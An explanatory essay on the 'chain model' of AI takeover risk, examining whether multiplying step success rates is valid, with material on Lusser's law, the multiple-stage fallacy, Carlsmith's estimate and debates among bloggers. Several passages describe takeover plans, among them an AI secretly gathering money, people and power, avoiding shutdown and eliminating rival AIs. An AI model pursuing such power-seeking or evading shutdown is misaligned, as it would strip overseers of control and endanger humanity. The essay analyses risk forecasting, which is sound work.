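# The chain model of AI takeover success and its assumption that steps are independent

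## The argument that success rates multiply, and what it assumes

The chain model is a way to estimate how likely an AI would be to succeed if it tried to seize power from humanity. It treats the attempt as a plan with many steps, all of which must succeed, and multiplies their success rates to get the chance that the whole plan succeeds. Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe reason this way, often without writing out the multiplication, and conclude that a takeover would probably fail. Their opponents reply that this method gives estimates that are too low. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether a takeover attempt has the structure it requires.

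In this debate, a takeover means that one AI system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over the world against humanity's will. This requires the ability to defeat everyone who resists, so an attack that kills many people before governments contain it does not count. *The bullseye framework*, a sceptical essay by a computational physicist on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such an attack a "warning shot".

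The argument runs as follows.

1. To take over, an AI system must carry out a plan with many steps.
2. The plan succeeds only if every step succeeds.
3. Each step has some chance of failing, even for a very capable system.
4. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is therefore the product of the success rates of the steps.
5. A product of many numbers below one is small.
6. So an attempted takeover will probably fail.

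If an AI system has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step plan, its chance of completing the first two steps without a failure is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. That chance falls to 77% after five steps and 60% after ten, and it drops below one half at the fourteenth. The chance of completing all 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the system would fail at the plan nearly two times in three.

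That figure supports the conclusion in line 6 only weakly. A greater than one-in-three chance of losing control of the world would alarm most people, so anyone who wants a reassuring number has to argue for more steps or lower success rates. Line 5 also needs a qualification, because the product stays large when the individual rates are close enough to one. To have a 90% chance of completing 20 steps, a system would need to succeed at each of them about 99.5% of the time. The table gives the product for some other combinations of step count and success rate.

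| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | below 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Small disagreements about the success rate of each step become large disagreements about the whole plan. If one person estimates that each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of success and another estimates 99%, they differ by nine percentage points on each step but by about seventy on the plan's chance of success.

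### The chain rule and the need for independence

Line 4 hides a choice between two kinds of multiplication. Probability theory has a general rule for the chance that two things both happen, the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability of B in those cases where A has happened. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any two events, provided that A is possible. It extends to a plan of any length. The success rate of a twenty-step plan is the success rate of the first step, times that of the second given that the first succeeded, times that of the third given that both earlier steps succeeded, and so on to the twentieth. Each factor is a conditional success rate, meaning how often a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

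The other kind of multiplication uses isolated success rates, meaning how often each step succeeds when someone tries it outside the plan. This shortcut gives the right answer when the steps are independent, which means that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another.

Multiplying the separate rates gives the right answer for two fair coins. Each coin lands heads half the time, and the first result doesn't affect the second. The conditional rate for the second coin, given that the first landed heads, is therefore still one half, and the chance of two heads is one quarter.

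The independence assumption fails when steps are positively correlated, meaning that success in one makes success in the other more likely. Suppose that 100 students take an algebra exam and a physics exam, and that 50 pass each. Multiplying the two pass rates gives a 25% chance that a student picked at random passed both. But a student who passed algebra probably works hard and can handle equations, and both help in physics. If 40 of the 50 students who passed algebra also passed physics, the chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The second number has to be the physics pass rate among students who passed algebra, not the 50% rate for the whole class.

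The 95% in the running example could therefore be either the conditional or the isolated success rate of each step. If it is the conditional rate, the plan succeeds 36% of the time, however the steps are related. Getting 36% from the isolated rate also requires assuming that the steps are independent.

This matters in practice because isolated rates are much easier to measure. A researcher can test how often a model breaks into a practice server or persuades a volunteer to send money. Nobody can observe how often a system succeeds at the twelfth step of a takeover after succeeding at the first eleven. Researchers therefore have to estimate the conditional rates, usually by starting from the isolated rates and judging how far to adjust them. Success at early steps may indicate an ability that also helps later, which raises the conditional rates, but those steps may also use up money or alert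 defenders, which lowers them.

TU Berlin's *System Reliability*, a set of course notes for engineers, states that "independence is a modeling assumption, not a physical law." The notes warn that formulas are too optimistic if they ignore dependence, such as when components share a power supply and so tend to fail together. This applies to a system with backups, where one power cut can disable both the main part and its spare. For a system in which every part has to work, ignoring dependence makes the estimate too pessimistic. PTC's *Product Rule*, a software vendor's guide to the same formula, considers two equally strong items under the same mechanical shock. If a shock that breaks one always breaks the other, the pair is as reliable as a single item, and so more reliable than the product suggests. In the running example, if the 20 steps each still had a 95% chance of success but always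 succeeded or failed together, the whole plan would also have a 95% chance of success.

### The engineering origin of the rule and its four assumptions

The product formula comes from reliability engineering, the study of how often technical systems fail. A series system is one that works only if all its components work. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War all failed, despite efforts to supply high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant on the project, worked out that the reliability of a series system equals the product of the reliabilities of its components, so a machine with very many good parts can still be unreliable. The rule is now called Lusser's law, although the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) credits the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka.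 Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, compared components to links in a chain and calculated that a missile with 50 of them in series, each 99% reliable, is 60% reliable, while one with 300 is 5% reliable.

The Department of Defense handbook lists three conditions for the series formula: the system depends on every component, the failure of one component is the failure of the whole, and no failure makes another more or less likely. The handbook adds that independence usually holds "for most practical purposes" and that where it does not, one must calculate with conditional probabilities. A missile in flight also meets a fourth condition, since nobody can replace a part and resume the flight. Applying the formula to a takeover plan turns these four conditions into assumptions about the plan.

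1. The steps are independent. Success or failure at one step gives no information about the others.
2. The plan needs every step. No step is optional, and there is only one route, meaning one complete set of steps that would be enough for takeover.
3. Each step gets one try.
4. Every failure is fatal, in the sense that it ends the takeover attempt.

The last two assumptions overlap, because a failure that ends the attempt also rules out another try. But a step can allow only one try without its failure ending the attempt. An AI system that misses its one chance to copy itself onto a certain server cannot retry that step, but if nobody noticed, it can look for a substitute. A failure is recoverable when the system can repeat the step or, as here, replace it with another.

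Of the four assumptions, only independence can be dropped without giving up the multiplication, since each step's isolated success rate can be replaced with its rate conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If any of the other three is false, an attempt can succeed even though a step has failed. The product over a single list of steps then gives only the chance of a takeover in which every step succeeds, rather than the total chance of takeover.

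Missile engineers did not treat the assumptions as fixed. Carhart recommended designing missiles so that the second one no longer held. Two guidance systems that are each 75% reliable are 94% reliable together if one takes over when the other fails. His history of the V-2, the German rocket that followed, also shows that a great deal depends on what counts as the attempt. Only two of the first eighteen rockets performed successfully. Each launch fitted the chain model, since it was a single try that one fault could end. The programme as a whole did not fit it, because the engineers kept firing rockets, made some 62,000 changes during production, and reached a reliability of 75 to 80% in the campaign against London and Antwerp. Whether an attempted takeover resembles one launch or the whole programme is a question about the third and fourth assumptions, and the formula cannot settle it.

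### Actions, stages and premises

People in this debate describe three different things as chains: the individual actions of an AI agent, the stages of a takeover plan, and the premises of an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. All three can lead people to multiply the probabilities of the links, and people often use evidence about one kind of chain in arguments about another.

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it take many actions in a row, such as typing commands and reading the results. A long task can involve hundreds or thousands of actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. In the textbook picture, errors at each action are independent and the chance of success falls exponentially as the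 task gets longer. The survey calls this "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

An agent that takes 1,000 actions and gets each one right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of a flawless run, almost the same as for 20 steps at 95%, but the two cases are otherwise different. Many errors in individual actions are trivial. For example, an agent might mistype a command, read the error message and type it again. A study that found agents recovering from such slips would be good evidence about actions, but it would not show that a system could recover after investigators had traced a theft of money to it, because the system would then face an opponent who had become suspicious.

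A takeover plan has far fewer stages, between three and twenty in most accounts, and each is far larger. *The bullseye framework* counts "four or five different wildly difficult steps" in a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. One of them is inventing nanofactories from scratch. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, another sceptical essay, concentrates on three obstacles, which are speeding up science by adding intelligence, building novel weapons, and manipulating large groups of people. Evidence about a stage usually bears only on that stage and the plans that contain it. For instance, *The bullseye framework* argues that no system could model proteins accurately enough to build a nanofactory without long trial and error in a laboratory. If that is right, Yudkowsky's scenario becomes slower and easier to detect, but it doesn't affect how reliably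 an agent types commands or any plan that doesn't need nanofactories.

The third chain consists of the premises in a forecaster's argument. A typical argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has about five: people will build sufficiently capable systems within some period, they will have strong incentives to use them, giving the systems the intended goals will prove hard, some of the systems will seek power, and those systems will succeed. A forecaster who gives each premise 80%, conditional on the ones before it, arrives at 33%. Critics call this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. These percentages are degrees of belief, and a false premise is not a failed action that an AI could retry. If nobody builds the systems, for example, no attempt takes place.

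Dependence between premises also has its own causes. *The bullseye framework* observes that a weaker AI may be less inclined to attempt a takeover because it correctly sees that it would lose. Motive and ability are therefore correlated, and one cannot simply multiply their probabilities. Measuring an agent's errors on programming tasks could not reveal that correlation, and a forecaster's five judgements could depend strongly on one another even if those errors were perfectly independent.

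The three chains are nested. The final premise, that the attempt succeeds, covers all the stages of the plan, and each stage covers many actions. Multiplying the success rates of the stages together, and then by a separate probability that the attempt succeeds, counts the same failures twice. The 20 steps of the running example are stages of a plan unless the text says otherwise.

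## The case that a plan with many steps will probably fail

Sceptics about takeover mostly argue that even a very capable system would often fail at particular stages. They then claim that any plan contains several such stages.

### Stages that intelligence alone may not complete

The bullseye framework treats AI development as a race between two targets, which are systems that have no wish to kill or enslave humanity and systems that are able to. The physicist who proposed it expects developers to hit the safe target first, with failed rebellions along the way prompting more monitoring, regulation and research. In one illustrative story, only one system in a billion is ever able to conquer the world, while the share of friendly systems climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand and then to one half. The physicist does not claim that this story is likely, but it shows that the view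 requires defences to improve at least as fast as the systems do.

On this view, world domination is a distant target because every plan for it contains steps that nobody can compute in advance. Some calculations are too large. Simulating even a few atoms by exactly solving the Schrödinger equation, which governs how atoms and molecules behave, would need more units of memory than the universe has atoms. Physicists therefore use approximations, which may not become accurate enough for the plan even with more computing power. Other problems lack the necessary information. No system, however intelligent, can work out a stranger's password on the first try from a chat log. In both cases, the planner can proceed only by trying something, looking at the result and adjusting.

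Experiments take time, sometimes go wrong through bad luck, and leave traces that investigators can find. A laboratory project that runs for years gives defenders more chances to notice the AI, which also lowers its conditional success rate at everything it tries later.

The physicist also doubts that training would remove the flaws that matter. Developers find and correct errors in the work they train a system to do, but they have no reason to correct its errors in taking over the world. A system could excel at its work and keep its other flaws, as Bobby Fischer excelled at chess while believing in conspiracies. One reply is that companies will want AI to be good at strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organisations, all of which would help in a takeover. The physicist's argument is therefore strongest for the stages that least resemble commercial work.

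The critique of takeover scenarios reaches a similar conclusion from the history of industry and science. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. The critique infers that even a highly capable AI would need years to design and build a nanofactory, and that the specialised equipment, materials and staff would make the project hard to keep secret. A bacterium meant to kill most of humanity would need long testing on living organisms. The critique also notes that the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no clear acceleration in scientific progress. AlphaZero mastered the board game Go within about a day by playing against itself, but it is a poor guide to how fast an AI could advance science.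 Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a scientist cannot make discoveries by competing against a copy.

Its third obstacle is manipulating people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers partly through personal presence, which an AI communicating by text or video would lack. If the AI used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. Governments could freeze its money and blockade any territory it held.

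These points differ in strength. The F-35 took human designers fifteen years, and many fast AI systems working together could shorten such design work, but they could not speed up tests that depend on waiting for animals to fall ill. The claim about persuasion relies on examples of historical leaders, although researchers can directly test how well an AI persuades people by text.

Neither essay calculates how delay affects the chance of success, but one can estimate this using a hazard rate. Suppose defenders had a 10% chance each year of discovering a secret weapons project they had not yet found. A fifteen-year project would stay hidden 21% of the time, and a three-year project 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement about this stage therefore depends on how much AI could speed up physical work.

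A single stage of this kind can be enough to make a plan likely to fail, because a product of success rates is never larger than the smallest of them. If an AI that has completed every earlier stage has a 20% chance of building the weapon, the whole plan has at most a 20% chance of success, even if the AI is perfect at the other 19 stages. This limit holds however the stages depend on one another, so the physicist's argument is stronger than one that only counts steps. But the argument works only if every workable plan contains such a stage.

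### How many steps a given reliability allows

Where no single stage is that hard, the case for doubt has to rest on the number of steps. Suppose that every step has the same conditional success rate, p, and that a planner wants the whole plan to succeed at some rate s. The plan can then have H steps, where

p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln s / ln p

With p at 95% and s at 50%, H is 13.5, so the running example falls below a 50% chance of success at its fourteenth step. The table gives H for other values.

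| Success rate per step | Steps at 90% overall | Steps at 50% overall | Steps at 10% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1 | 13.5 | 45 |
| 99% | 10.5 | 69 | 229 |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |

The sceptic is right that long plans require extreme reliability. For an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, an AI would have to succeed at each about 99.93% of the time. But small gains in reliability make much longer plans feasible. When errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible plan about ten times as long. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% makes it about five times as long, and raises the chance of completing a 20-step plan from 36% to 82%.

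The claim that a takeover needs many steps gives a reason for doubt only if it specifies a number of steps and a success rate, and explains why that rate should persist as AI improves. The physicist's explanation is that people will strengthen their defences after each failed rebellion.

When an AI would attempt a takeover also depends on the chance of success it requires. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a system that waits for a 90% chance overall can attempt a plan with only two steps, while one willing to gamble on a 10% chance can attempt a plan with 45. The physicist expects some systems to gamble, because a system that waits may lose out to a more powerful rival with different goals. That would make attempts more common and the average attempt less likely to succeed.

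### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the same formula to text generation on a slide for a talk at Harvard. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" unless redesigned.

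The links in his chain are tokens, which are even smaller than an agent's actions, and he was writing about whether answers are correct. To apply his argument to takeover, a sceptic has to add the inference that a system that cannot write a long correct answer presumably cannot carry out a long plan.

The slide gives no value for e. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) calculates that a 1% error rate would leave only 37% of 100-token answers correct. By the formula for H, half of all answers would be wrong at 69 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. Yet the paper observes that language models write several coherent pages. The formula could still be right if the error rate is lower. If e were 0.07%, half of all 1,000-token answers would be correct. Researchers need success rates at several lengths to tell a low error rate from a wrong formula.

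*Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the formula, proposing that a small fraction of tokens carry most of a text's structure and that these "key tokens" have a separate error rate. If a 1,000-token answer had 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and almost no errors elsewhere, it would be correct about 82% of the time. This is still a chain of independent links, but a much shorter one. It predicts a higher success rate than LeCun does when the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text.

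Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it wrote. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether errors are independent and whether a system that checks its own output can recover from them.

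### Multiplying the premises of a catastrophe

Two bloggers have assessed the wider argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by treating its premises as links in a chain and multiplying their probabilities. Most of the premises concern what people build and how the resulting systems behave.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, Rohit Krishnan models his "Strange equation" on Frank Drake's 1961 equation for estimating the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. Krishnan multiplies nine probabilities: that an AI will have real intelligence, goals of its own and the ability to act in the world, and that it will be uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving, deceptive and fast to develop. Even if each probability were 80%, the product would be only 13%, and at 50% each it would be 0.2%.

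Krishnan assumes that the factors are independent because each can occur without the others. For example, an AI could improve itself without doing so quickly. But that shows only that the factors are distinct, and distinct factors can still be correlated, as the algebra and physics results were. His better defence is that a careful forecaster adjusts each factor in light of the others. This amounts to using conditional probabilities, which don't require independence. He accepts that the factors would be correlated for an extremely intelligent AI, and he restricts his estimate to less extreme systems. He also grants that most of the factors depend on time and that an AI with many of these properties will probably exist eventually, so any overall estimate needs a date.

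In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent this and estimates the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have failed.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe still ahead |
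|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods do so | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The final 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. He puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8%. He considers 2.6% alarming and wants far more work on prevention.

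Almost all of his optimism comes from the middle three rows. Once an AI has reached the last row, he gives it an 80% chance of being able to kill or disempower everyone. He raised this from 70% after learning that advanced models might soon run on a personal computer, but the total rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. His estimate therefore supports the claim that a superintelligent AI will probably never make a serious takeover attempt, but gives little support to the claim that an attempt would fail because it has many steps.

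### Low conditional rates and human resistance

The objection that the argument assumes independence does not apply to anyone who multiplies conditional probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of each necessary step given that the earlier ones had happened. They were addressing a different question, whether AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would exist by 2043. *What are the odds?* (2025) states the same rule for catastrophe, which happens only if four safeguards all fail: a technical stall in AI progress, a cultural stall, alignment of the AI, and human oversight.

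Multiplying the conditional probabilities does not necessarily give a low answer. If each of the four safeguards had a 90% chance of failing once the earlier ones had failed, the chance of catastrophe would be 66%. Anyone making the sceptical argument has to explain why the conditional rates would be low.

The best explanation is that people resist. Success at one stage of a takeover can alert the people who will oppose the next, whereas a working part in a missile does not cause the next part to fail. The bullseye essay points out that humans control the world's resources, can fight without computers or electricity, and accept drastic measures when they face a serious threat. Until an AI openly rebels, they would also lose little by deleting it.

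Suppose the AI works in secret for the first ten steps of the 20-step plan, with a 99% chance of success at each. Governments then discover it, and its chance falls to 85% at each of the last ten. The whole plan succeeds about 18% of the time, half the original 36%. The proponent can therefore grant that the AI is more than 95% reliable when nobody opposes it and still conclude that the plan is less likely to succeed than first estimated.

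The 85% figure is the weak point, because no experiment has measured it and because success can weaken the opposition. An AI that has quietly acquired money, computing power and human allies may find the later stages easier than one that starts with none of them. The proponent's case is strongest when an early stage of the plan is hard to hide, such as building a weapons factory, and weakest when the AI can gather strength unnoticed. Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, also warns that people can call their estimates conditional without adjusting them enough.

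### How finely to divide a plan

Engineers who multiply reliabilities start from a parts list and test data for the parts. A takeover plan has no parts list, so the person making the estimate decides how many steps it contains. This choice doesn't distort the estimate if they adjust the success rates to match. When someone splits a step with a 95% success rate in two, the rates of the two halves must still multiply to 95%, where the second rate assumes the first half succeeded. If the halves are equally hard, each needs a rate of about 97.5%. More generally, if someone divides a step with success rate p into m equally hard parts, each part needs a rate of p^(1/m).

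The 20-step plan can therefore also be described as four stages at about 77% each, or as 1,000 small steps at about 99.9% each. All three versions succeed about 36% of the time. But someone who splits each of the 20 steps in two and leaves the success rate at 95% per step gets 13%, although the plan hasn't changed.

It is easy to make the mistake of giving every step a 95% chance, because that seems a cautious estimate for a step of almost any size. Bentham's Bulldog admits that enough stages, with false modesty about each, can make almost any event look improbable. The same error can also make a disaster look likely. Harms imagines someone who divides humanity's survival into a hundred years and gives each a 99% chance because that sounds reasonable. This implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century, even though the forecaster had no evidence for the 99%.

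Krishnan worries that merging his factors into very few steps would leave people guessing the probability of a single event, or using a word like "intelligence" to cover everything from solving problems to escaping control. Dividing a plan into steps is useful when it separates questions that call for different evidence, such as whether an AI could design a weapon and whether it could obtain the materials unnoticed. A forecaster can also estimate the plan's chance of success twice, once using a few large stages and once using many small ones. If the two results differ widely, at least one set of probabilities is wrong, and there is no particular reason to trust the lower result more.

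## The case that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low

Yudkowsky argues that people who split a prediction into stages and multiply the probabilities tend to get a number that is too low. He named this the multiple-stage fallacy about a decade ago. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms quotes Yudkowsky's account of the three mistakes behind it.

1. People don't adjust enough for the earlier stages. A world in which those stages have happened may be very different from the one the forecaster expects.
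2. People overlook alternatives. If there is more than one way to reach a stage, the outcome doesn't need everything on the list.
3. People prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones. A long enough list then pushes the product towards zero, whatever the event.

The mistakes are in the list of stages and the probabilities assigned to them. The chain rule still holds, so anyone who cites the fallacy as a reason never to multiply has misread it.

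Adjusting for the earlier stages can lower a probability as well as raise it. Suppose an AI developer has had three safety problems and fixed each one after it appeared. Even though the fixes worked, the record shows three failures to prevent a problem, so it should lower our estimate that the developer will prevent a fourth before it does any damage. The estimate should be higher for a developer that had prevented all three.

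### The forecast of Donald Trump's nomination

The usual example of the fallacy is Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver is the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. As Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* recounts, he listed six hurdles, including a period of heightened scrutiny and an endgame in which party leaders might do everything they could to stop Trump. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

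Scientific American objects that Silver wrongly treated the hurdles as independent. But in the passage that Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints, Silver assumes a 50% chance of surviving "each subsequent stage", which could mean the chance of surviving that stage after surviving the earlier ones. If so, the multiplication was valid without independence, and the mistake was to keep the chance at 50% for every stage. A candidate who reaches the endgame has shown that he can withstand scrutiny, and party leaders have much less chance of stopping him.

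If Trump's chance had started at 50% and risen to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the later hurdles, the product would have been 14%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result falls within the range Silver later considered reasonable. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes him as writing that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". The number of hurdles was also arbitrary. At 50% each, four hurdles would have given Trump a 6% chance and seven would have given him 0.8%.

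Silver attributed the miss to political factors and the difficulty of the analysis, while *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) argues that the model itself was flawed. The case shows clearly how the mistake happens, but it is weak evidence that staged forecasts are usually too low. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and critics picked this forecast after they knew the result. Even the corrected estimate implied that Trump would probably lose. Showing a general bias would require comparing many staged forecasts with what happened.

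### Harms's charge against Bentham's Bulldog

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of making all three mistakes in his five-stage estimate, which put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog had expected the charge, and replies that he explicitly conditioned each estimate on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He also says his case differs from Silver's, because a candidate who has cleared three hurdles will probably clear the rest, while Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think building misaligned agents makes it close to certain that everyone dies. He adds that people also err in the other direction, by accepting a long argument without multiplying the chances that each part is right.

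Harms grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but he doubts that Bentham's Bulldog has really imagined the later stages. He objects to taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step from general experience rather than from the details of the case. A forecaster making a conditional estimate has to think about exactly those details.

Bentham's Bulldog gives each of the two alignment stages a 70% chance of success. If ordinary training failed, that should persuade him that alignment is harder than he thought, and that more sophisticated methods are also less likely to work. If he lowered his figure for those methods to 40%, and the chance that people shut AI down after a near miss from 60% to 40%, his total would triple to 7.8%.

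He could answer that he has already made the adjustment, and that he would have given the sophisticated methods 90% if ordinary training had not failed first. Nobody can tell from the finished estimate how much he adjusted it. To settle the point, someone would have to ask him what he would have estimated for the same stage without the earlier failures, and then judge whether the difference is large enough.

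Harms also describes catastrophes that fall outside the five stages. People could use an obedient AI to build a bioweapon, a single power-hungry system among many friendly ones could hold humanity hostage, or humans could gradually lose control as they compete with AI. Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk from misuse separately, at 8%, so the bioweapon example does not show that his 2.6% is wrong. The other two are stronger objections, because they are ways of losing control that his list may not capture.

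### A poll on a ten-step takeover plan

Respondents to an informal Twitter poll answered a question about whether an AI takeover attempt would succeed. They had to assume that a superintelligent AI was loose on the internet, was much faster than humans, could copy itself, and was determined to kill everyone. To keep the plan simple, they also had to assume that the AI could not make itself more intelligent or invent anything fundamentally new.

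The plan had ten steps. The AI would get money, get people to work for it, use them to accomplish things in the world, stop rival superintelligent AIs from existing, gather more power, repeat these moves as needed, avoid a shutdown when people noticed, have its people take control, automate the infrastructure, and kill everyone. Respondents judged whether each step would work if the earlier ones had.

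Of the respondents, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured to succeed at the plan as a whole and 49.1% thought it was not. When asked only about the fourth step, stopping rival AIs, 43.7% expected success and 48.6% did not. The poll's author, who thinks an AI in this position would obviously win, noticed that multiplying the results for the separate steps would give the AI much worse odds than respondents gave it overall. He concluded that the answers must be highly correlated, with mostly the same 30% of people rejecting each of the last five steps.

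A rough calculation supports him. If 30% of respondents rejected each of those five steps and their answers on different steps were unrelated, at most 17% would accept all five, and only about 7% would accept the fourth step as well. But 34.1% favoured the AI overall, and all of them should have accepted every step, because a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. So it must largely have been the same people who accepted each step.

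This assumes that respondents were consistent, which the poll's author couldn't check because he had only the totals for each question. Some respondents seem to have ignored the instruction to assume earlier success. About a third thought humans would still survive at the last step, when the AI already controlled the world and had automated its infrastructure. Respondents also chose to take part and came from one writer's unusual audience, so the poll can't show what the public or experts believe. Correlated answers about a takeover also don't show that the steps of a real one would succeed or fail together.

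The poll does suggest how a doubter could get an answer that is too low. Someone who thinks that intelligence confers little power may doubt all ten steps for that one reason. If they give each step 60% and multiply, they get 0.6%, but they have counted the same doubt ten times. If the AI has already made money, hired people and eliminated its rivals, then intelligence does confer a good deal of power, and their estimates for the later steps should be higher than 60%.

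Many respondents may have objected mainly to the fourth step. Almost as many people rejected it as rejected the whole plan, and an AI that fails at it faces opponents as capable as itself. These respondents would then be doubting the plan because of one hard stage, as the bullseye essay does with nanofactories.

### Carlsmith's stages and his reviewers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known staged estimate of the danger from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The estimate has six premises about the period before 2070. The first five are the typical stages, from capable systems becoming feasible to a successful takeover, and the sixth is that the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith calls systems capable if they can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

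Carlsmith puts the overall probability above 10%. He discusses the dangers of his method, including people's reluctance to give very high probabilities, and cites Yudkowsky and a 2016 discussion by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims and lists a separate precondition that some systems know they are AIs and know whether they are in training or in use.

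Carlsmith also treats an estimate based on his premises as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all of them being true. Such cases may add little to the estimate, since most routes to catastrophe probably require most of the premises. An AI can't take over unless someone has built it, and people rarely build expensive systems without an incentive. The stages of a takeover plan are easier to replace. An AI that needs money could steal it, earn it or persuade someone to give it.

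Several people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities for each stage. An informal analysis of these reviews checked whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one stage also gave high probabilities to others. It first converted each probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. Of the 15 correlation coefficients, one for each pair of the six stages, 13 were positive. If each coefficient had an even chance of being positive, independently of the rest, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time.

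That calculation treats the 15 coefficients as independent, but they all come from the same six columns of numbers. If estimates for one stage rise with those for a second, and those for the second rise with those for a third, then estimates for the first and third will probably rise together. With only about ten reviewers, one person who gives unusually high numbers for every stage can also make many coefficients positive. Thirteen positive results are therefore less surprising than the 0.4% figure implies. A better test would shuffle the answers within each stage many times and count how often 13 positive coefficients appeared by chance.

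One reviewer, Nate Soares, had given combined estimates for groups of stages, and the analyst split each one evenly among the stages in that group. This gave Soares identical high numbers for several stages, which helped create the pattern. The analyst warned that readers should put almost no trust in the significance figure.

Even a sound test would measure how reviewers' opinions about the stages vary together, not whether the stages themselves depend on one another. Two reviewers could both believe that the stages are independent, but one could give every stage a higher probability than the other does. Their estimates for different stages would then be perfectly correlated. If every reviewer gave the same numbers, the estimates would show no correlation, however strongly the stages depended on one another.

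Correlated opinions still matter when someone combines them. Suppose two equally credible reviewers judge a two-stage argument. The first gives each stage 90%, so her product is 81%. The second gives each stage 10%, so his product is 1%. The average of their products is 41%, but averaging their estimates for each stage before multiplying gives 50% for both stages and a product of only 25%.

The higher figure is right for someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. If the first stage happens, that person should become 90% confident in the reviewer who expected it. The chance of the second stage then rises from 50% to 82%, and 0.5 × 0.82 is 41%. Multiplying the averages for each stage can also give an answer that is too high. If one reviewer gives the stages 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, both products are 9%, but the averages still multiply to 25%.

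The same effect appears in the 20-step plan. Suppose one reviewer gives every step a 99% chance of success and another gives every step 91%. Averaging their estimates for each step gives 95%, which multiplies to 36% over 20 steps. Averaging their totals for the whole plan, 82% and 15%, gives 48%.

### Why multiplication can still be useful

People who want a high estimate can always claim that a low product comes from adjusting the probabilities too little. Yudkowsky lists mistakes but doesn't say how far to raise a number, so his list could be used to justify almost any answer. A critic who uses it responsibly has to name a stage, explain what the earlier successes would reveal about it, and give a different probability. Using the phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" doesn't meet any of these requirements, though Harms's complaint about the outside view meets some of them.

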